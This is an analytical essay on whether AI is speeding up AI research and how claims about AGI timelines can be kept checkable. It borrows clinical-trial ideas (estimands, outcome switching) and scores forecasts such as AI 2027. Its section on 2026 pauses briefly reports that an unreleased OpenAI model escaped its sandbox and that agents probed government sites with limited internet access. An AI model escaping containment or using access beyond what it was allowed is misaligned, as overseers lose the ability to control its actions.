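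So it matters whether each new model adds more help than the last. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had no confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant.

### From twice the pace to a date

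*When AI builds itself* appeared in June, before METR's assessment. Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, called it "a bait and switch", arguing that Anthropic warned of AI that builds its own successors but had shown only faster coding under human control. He was partly right, because the company then had no public measurement of how much AI had sped up AI progress, and its most striking figures were about code. But Anthropic was too open for this to count as a switch, since it had also reported on research tasks, said that lines of code overstate the gain, and stated that AI could not yet build its successor.

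Some readers equated faster progress with recursive self-improvement. Leighton Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, wrote in November that if Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, it had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic's definition requires an AI that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and a company could progress twice as fast with employees using AI only as an assistant. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) kept closer to METR's finding, reporting faster improvement "on certain tasks" and that AI could be responsible for about 80% of it.

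Amodei and others claimed that AI is speeding up AI research. For most of 2026, the public evidence covered only the share of code written by AI, the amount of code produced, and employees' impressions of their own productivity. In November, METR assessed the claim for one company and found it probably true, with wide uncertainty and much of the evidence not public.

Nobody has scored the further claim that AGI will arrive sooner as a result. For a rough calculation based on METR's figures, suppose AGI is four years away at the pace the field would keep without AI's help. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast from now on, as at Anthropic, AGI comes about nineteen months sooner. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and the same guess that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it comes about eleven months sooner. Both results assume that the speedup stays constant and that AGI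 depends on the same abilities as the benchmarks. Marcus rejects the second assumption. He thinks AGI will require new ideas, and if AI does not help people find them, faster coding may hardly change the date.

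## How to keep the terms of a claim fixed

The estimate that AI's help could bring AGI eleven to nineteen months closer is rough, but it rests on stated assumptions that a reader can check, unlike the claim that "AI is shortening timelines." A speaker can prevent most shifts in a claim's terms by stating six things before the argument starts.

### What a claim about acceleration should state

Take "X shortened timelines", where X is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The numbers in this version are only illustrative.

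| What to state | Filled in for o1 |
|---|---|
| The development | OpenAI trains o1 and previews it in September 2024. |
| The baseline | OpenAI trains no reasoning model until another company has released one. Other companies follow the plans they had in mid-2024. |
| The definition of AGI | AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. It counts from the day it first exists, released or not. |
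| The size of the effect | AGI comes two to eight months sooner, with 80% confidence. |
| The route | The field moves onto a faster trend earlier than it would have. |
| Evidence that would change the estimate | Lower, if records show that Google, Anthropic or DeepSeek already had a working reasoning model. Higher, if they had tried the method and given up. |

The top of the range is roughly the gain already calculated for a rival a year behind OpenAI, seven and a half months. By the same formula, a rival three months behind gains 3 × (1 − 1 ÷ 2.7), or about two months, and a rival one month behind gains under three weeks. The two sides would then be arguing about how far behind the rivals were, which company records could help to settle.

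A rise in investment after o1, or a shift by forecasters to earlier dates, changes the estimate in the last row only if it bears on how long the rivals would have taken or how much faster the field then moved. A speaker who cannot fill in every row can still make a modest claim, such as "I think o1 brought AGI closer, but I can't say by how much", as long as she doesn't later defend it as if it had been a claim about years.

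### The estimand in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have faced this problem too. A drug company, its doctors and the regulator can all agree that a drug "works" while each has a different effect in mind. In November 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, finalised a guideline called E9(R1) that asks them to choose one effect beforehand. The American edition, FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), defines an *estimand* as a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial aims to estimate. An estimand specifies the treatment and the alternative, the patients, the variable that researchers measure, and how they summarise it across patients. It also covers *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean, such as a patient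 taking a second drug.

Suppose a new drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points and a dummy pill does nothing, but half the patients on the dummy pill start taking an older drug that lowers theirs by 10, so that group's average falls by 5. If the question is how patients fare whatever else they take, the new drug's effect is 12 − 5 = 7 points. If the question is how they would have fared had the older drug not been available, the effect is 12. Both answers are correct, so a company that hasn't chosen its question in advance can report whichever figure it prefers.

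A release has a smaller effect on the date of AGI if the baseline lets a rival company fill the gap, just as a new drug has a smaller effect if patients could take an older one instead. Wording that looks precise can still leave the baseline unclear. The FDA warns that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could describe a patient who cannot get the medicine or one who doesn't need it. Likewise, "if OpenAI had not trained o1" could mean that the company lacked the idea or that it held back out of caution, in which case it might have held back other models too.

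Under the guideline, researchers should also start from the clinical question, rather than choose a question to fit the data they plan to collect. People reverse this order when they measure investment or lines of code because the figures are available, then treat them as answers about AGI. The framework hasn't ended all argument in medicine. In December 2025, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) still listed points in the framework that needed clarification.

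### Outcome switching

The *outcomes* of a trial are the results that its researchers say in advance they will measure. *Outcome switching* means leaving some of these out of the published report, or adding others, without saying so. If a drug does nothing and researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, the probability that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold for significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who can choose their outcome afterwards will therefore usually find something to report by chance alone.

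*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) looked for outcome switching in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes. The team took each trial's outcomes from a protocol or public registry entry from before the trial began, compared them with the published report, and wrote to the journal about any discrepancy.

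Reports of the 67 trials gave 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones correctly, and added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a correction letter. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

Goldacre and colleagues counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the researchers had declared the change, since there are often good reasons to make one. They also didn't comment on anybody's motives. Both choices suit arguments about AGI, where people often forget what they first claimed. Some of the replies the team collected in a companion paper are relevant to those arguments too. Researchers who had left out an outcome answered that trials are hard work, or that other issues matter more. They may have been right, but readers still didn't know what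 had happened to the missing outcome.

A trial has a control group, which gives it a great advantage over any argument about AGI. Once researchers have fixed the estimand, they give the treatment to some patients at random and withhold it from others, who show roughly what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had not trained o1, so any estimate of its effect depends on judgement even when the terms of the claim are fixed. Researchers also register a trial before it produces data, while people usually say that a model brought AGI closer after they have seen what followed its release. By then, they can fix the terms only for evidence that has yet to come out, such as internal plans or former employees' accounts.

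### A prediction made checkable in advance

Forecasts are easier to score, because sooner or later the date arrives. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and described it as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In November 2025, long before the prediction fell due, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposed a test for it. Powerful AI would be able to do three kinds of work with almost no human help:

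- AI research and development;
- the remote part of research and development at a typical company or laboratory in most scientific fields;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI is obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

Anthropic's confidence was less clear. It wrote "we expect" in one statement, but in its formal submission it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic's probability was 50% and put its own at about 6%. A miss would then be about 1.9 times (94 ÷ 50) as likely on Redwood's view as on Anthropic's, which is weak evidence for Redwood. A hit would be about eight times (50 ÷ 6) as likely on Anthropic's view as on Redwood's. A miss in 2027 should therefore count against Anthropic less than a hit should count against Redwood.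 Redwood still asked those who had made the prediction to admit a miss if it came.

Redwood also worked out what progress Anthropic should expect along the way. With AI's help, research engineers would work 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and five times by September. By December, AI would do virtually all research engineering by itself. Redwood said beforehand that if progress matched the June checkpoint, it would raise its probability for early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%.

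The checkpoints for speed were hard to score because the Anthropic staff's spring 2026 estimate differed so much from Greenblatt's, and neither estimate was about research engineering alone. The December checkpoint is clearer, and AI will probably miss it, since Anthropic's researchers told METR in October that they still used AI mainly as an assistant. But the checkpoints were Redwood's reconstruction and Anthropic never adopted them, so Anthropic can reasonably say that its own prediction has until 2027.

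By the middle of that year, people should be able to agree on whether powerful AI arrived when Anthropic expected it. That will not tell them whether Anthropic, or anyone else, brought it closer, because powerful AI could arrive on time even if no single company had made any difference.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research, included many numerical predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares those for 2025 with what happened. For each one, the group divided the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Overall, the group estimated that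 progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The predictions were on record, but the grade still depended on choices the group made afterwards. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged over categories to keep that subject from dominating the grade. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. The group later also revised its main figure, to about 75%.

An error in the graph published with the original scenario caused another difficulty. The 80% time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of AI Futures Project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph. The group gave both figures, which was the best it could do, because the model showed what its assumptions implied but readers had seen the graph.

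The starting point for uplift changed after the group wrote the scenario. At the time, METR had not yet published its trial in which developers were slower with AI. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog explains that the group therefore set uplift in early 2025 too high, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. As a result, uplift scored very badly. A reply in the newsletter Second Thoughts attributes most of the low score to the group's revised view of the level of uplift, not to slow growth. The low score is therefore good evidence of how useful AI had become, but misleading about how fast it was getting more useful.

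Even a prediction about a single event can need interpretation. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its writer's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of news about AI proving theorems, the writer decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous on a closer look.

Grading the predictions in *AI 2027* against events can show that AI progress is behind the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. But the grading cannot show that anything delayed AI, because *AI 2027* is a forecast, not a baseline for how fast AI would otherwise have progressed.

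### How to change a criterion fairly

An open revision takes four steps:

1. Say that the criterion is changing.
2. Give the reason.
3. Score the old claim as true, false, too early to judge or too vague to judge.
4. Argue for the new claim, with its own terms fixed.

People should score the old claim before they begin the new argument, because few will go back to it afterwards. Goldacre and colleagues followed the rule in their own study. They reported all the original outcomes and declared two late additions that were not in their protocol, giving a reason for each. They counted the trials with any discrepancy in a main outcome to allow a comparison with an earlier review. They also counted the trials with a protocol online, because some editors had said that protocols were more reliable than registries.

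A change of forecast should also include both the old view and the new one. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), the writer says they had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, and now expect it to be a decent amount faster.

Fixed terms can have drawbacks. If the original criterion was poor, a rule against changing it could keep people arguing about the wrong thing for years. Metaculus's forecasters, for example, still have to consider a chatbot contest that no longer exists. Someone who cares about how much time is left to prepare for AGI would also gain little from a long dispute over whether GPT-3 moved its arrival date by four months or six.

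But the rule only fixes what a person has claimed. People can still drop the subject if they say how the old claim stands, even if only that it is "too early to judge". They can also name two quantities from the start. Similarly, when the effect that doctors care about most is harder to estimate reliably than another, the FDA recommends reporting both, with the limitations of each. A claimant could say that GPT-3 brought AGI a year closer and added two years of preparation time, and each part could then turn out true or false separately.

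A more serious drawback is that only people who make precise claims risk being shown wrong. Redwood Research was right to give Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. A clear claim that turns out wrong should count for more than one too vague to judge, because people at least learn something from the clear one.

### Did the 2026 pauses delay AGI?

A claim about delay, where the acceleration effect is negative, needs the same six things. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause lasted two weeks. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that a research model gained limited access to the internet in September, and that OpenAI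 paused for the second time in three months. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after that pause began. The two pauses total 25 days.

It would be easy to say that the August pause delayed AGI by two weeks. That would be true only if OpenAI is going to build AGI first, if it lost the full two weeks, and if nobody else would have got there in the meantime. If the pause affects only OpenAI,

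delay to AGI = the smaller of OpenAI's own delay and its lead over the next company

when OpenAI would otherwise have been first, and zero when it would not. For example, if OpenAI loses 14 days but its nearest rival would have built AGI five days after it, AGI comes five days later. In early 2026 AI Futures Project put the lead of the top American company at zero to two months, so the rival could matter a great deal.

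OpenAI's own delay could also be shorter or longer than 14 days. Its researchers could still plan experiments and analyse old ones during the pause, which would shorten the delay. If the people it moved to safety work stayed there after the pause ended, the delay could be longer. OpenAI's training schedules from before and after August would be the best evidence on both points.

The baseline also needs to be specified carefully. The natural one is a world in which the model escapes and OpenAI keeps training. A worse accident might then have followed, and governments might have responded by stopping everyone for a year. Compared with that outcome, the pause would have brought AGI closer. This is speculative, but it shows why "without the pause" doesn't fully describe the baseline.

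The definition of arrival also matters. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies might withhold new capabilities from the public. If AGI arrives when it first exists, withholding it from the public doesn't delay its arrival.

Dario Amodei had a much longer delay in mind. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make AI safer. A delay of one year would take 26 two-week pauses, with none of the lost work made up. Amodei was also describing what a slowdown might achieve, and he was counting the time until models reach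 "critical levels of capability", which may come before AGI or after it. Quoting him as evidence that the pauses delayed AGI by a year would get both of these points wrong.

A steady slowdown is a more realistic way to gain that much time. If the critical level is four years away, gaining one extra year requires progress at 80% (4 ÷ 5) of the unrestrained pace, and gaining two requires 67%. Amodei added that "progress will still seem fast", which fits the arithmetic. If the pace has doubled, as METR estimated for Anthropic, two-thirds of the new pace is still a third faster than the old one. The same progress would therefore look like an acceleration compared with 2025 and a two-year delay compared with an unrestrained 2027.

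Events since October have given little support to a claim of a long delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its security and barred internet access before resuming training. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and Anthropic's voluntary steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among the principles a speed limit on self-improving AI. Such a limit could delay AGI by far more than 25 days, but only once companies have to obey it.

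Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown rather than one or two. He disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety work needs. As for how much time the pauses have gained, a delay of some days is plausible, no delay is possible, and there is no evidence for a delay of a year.
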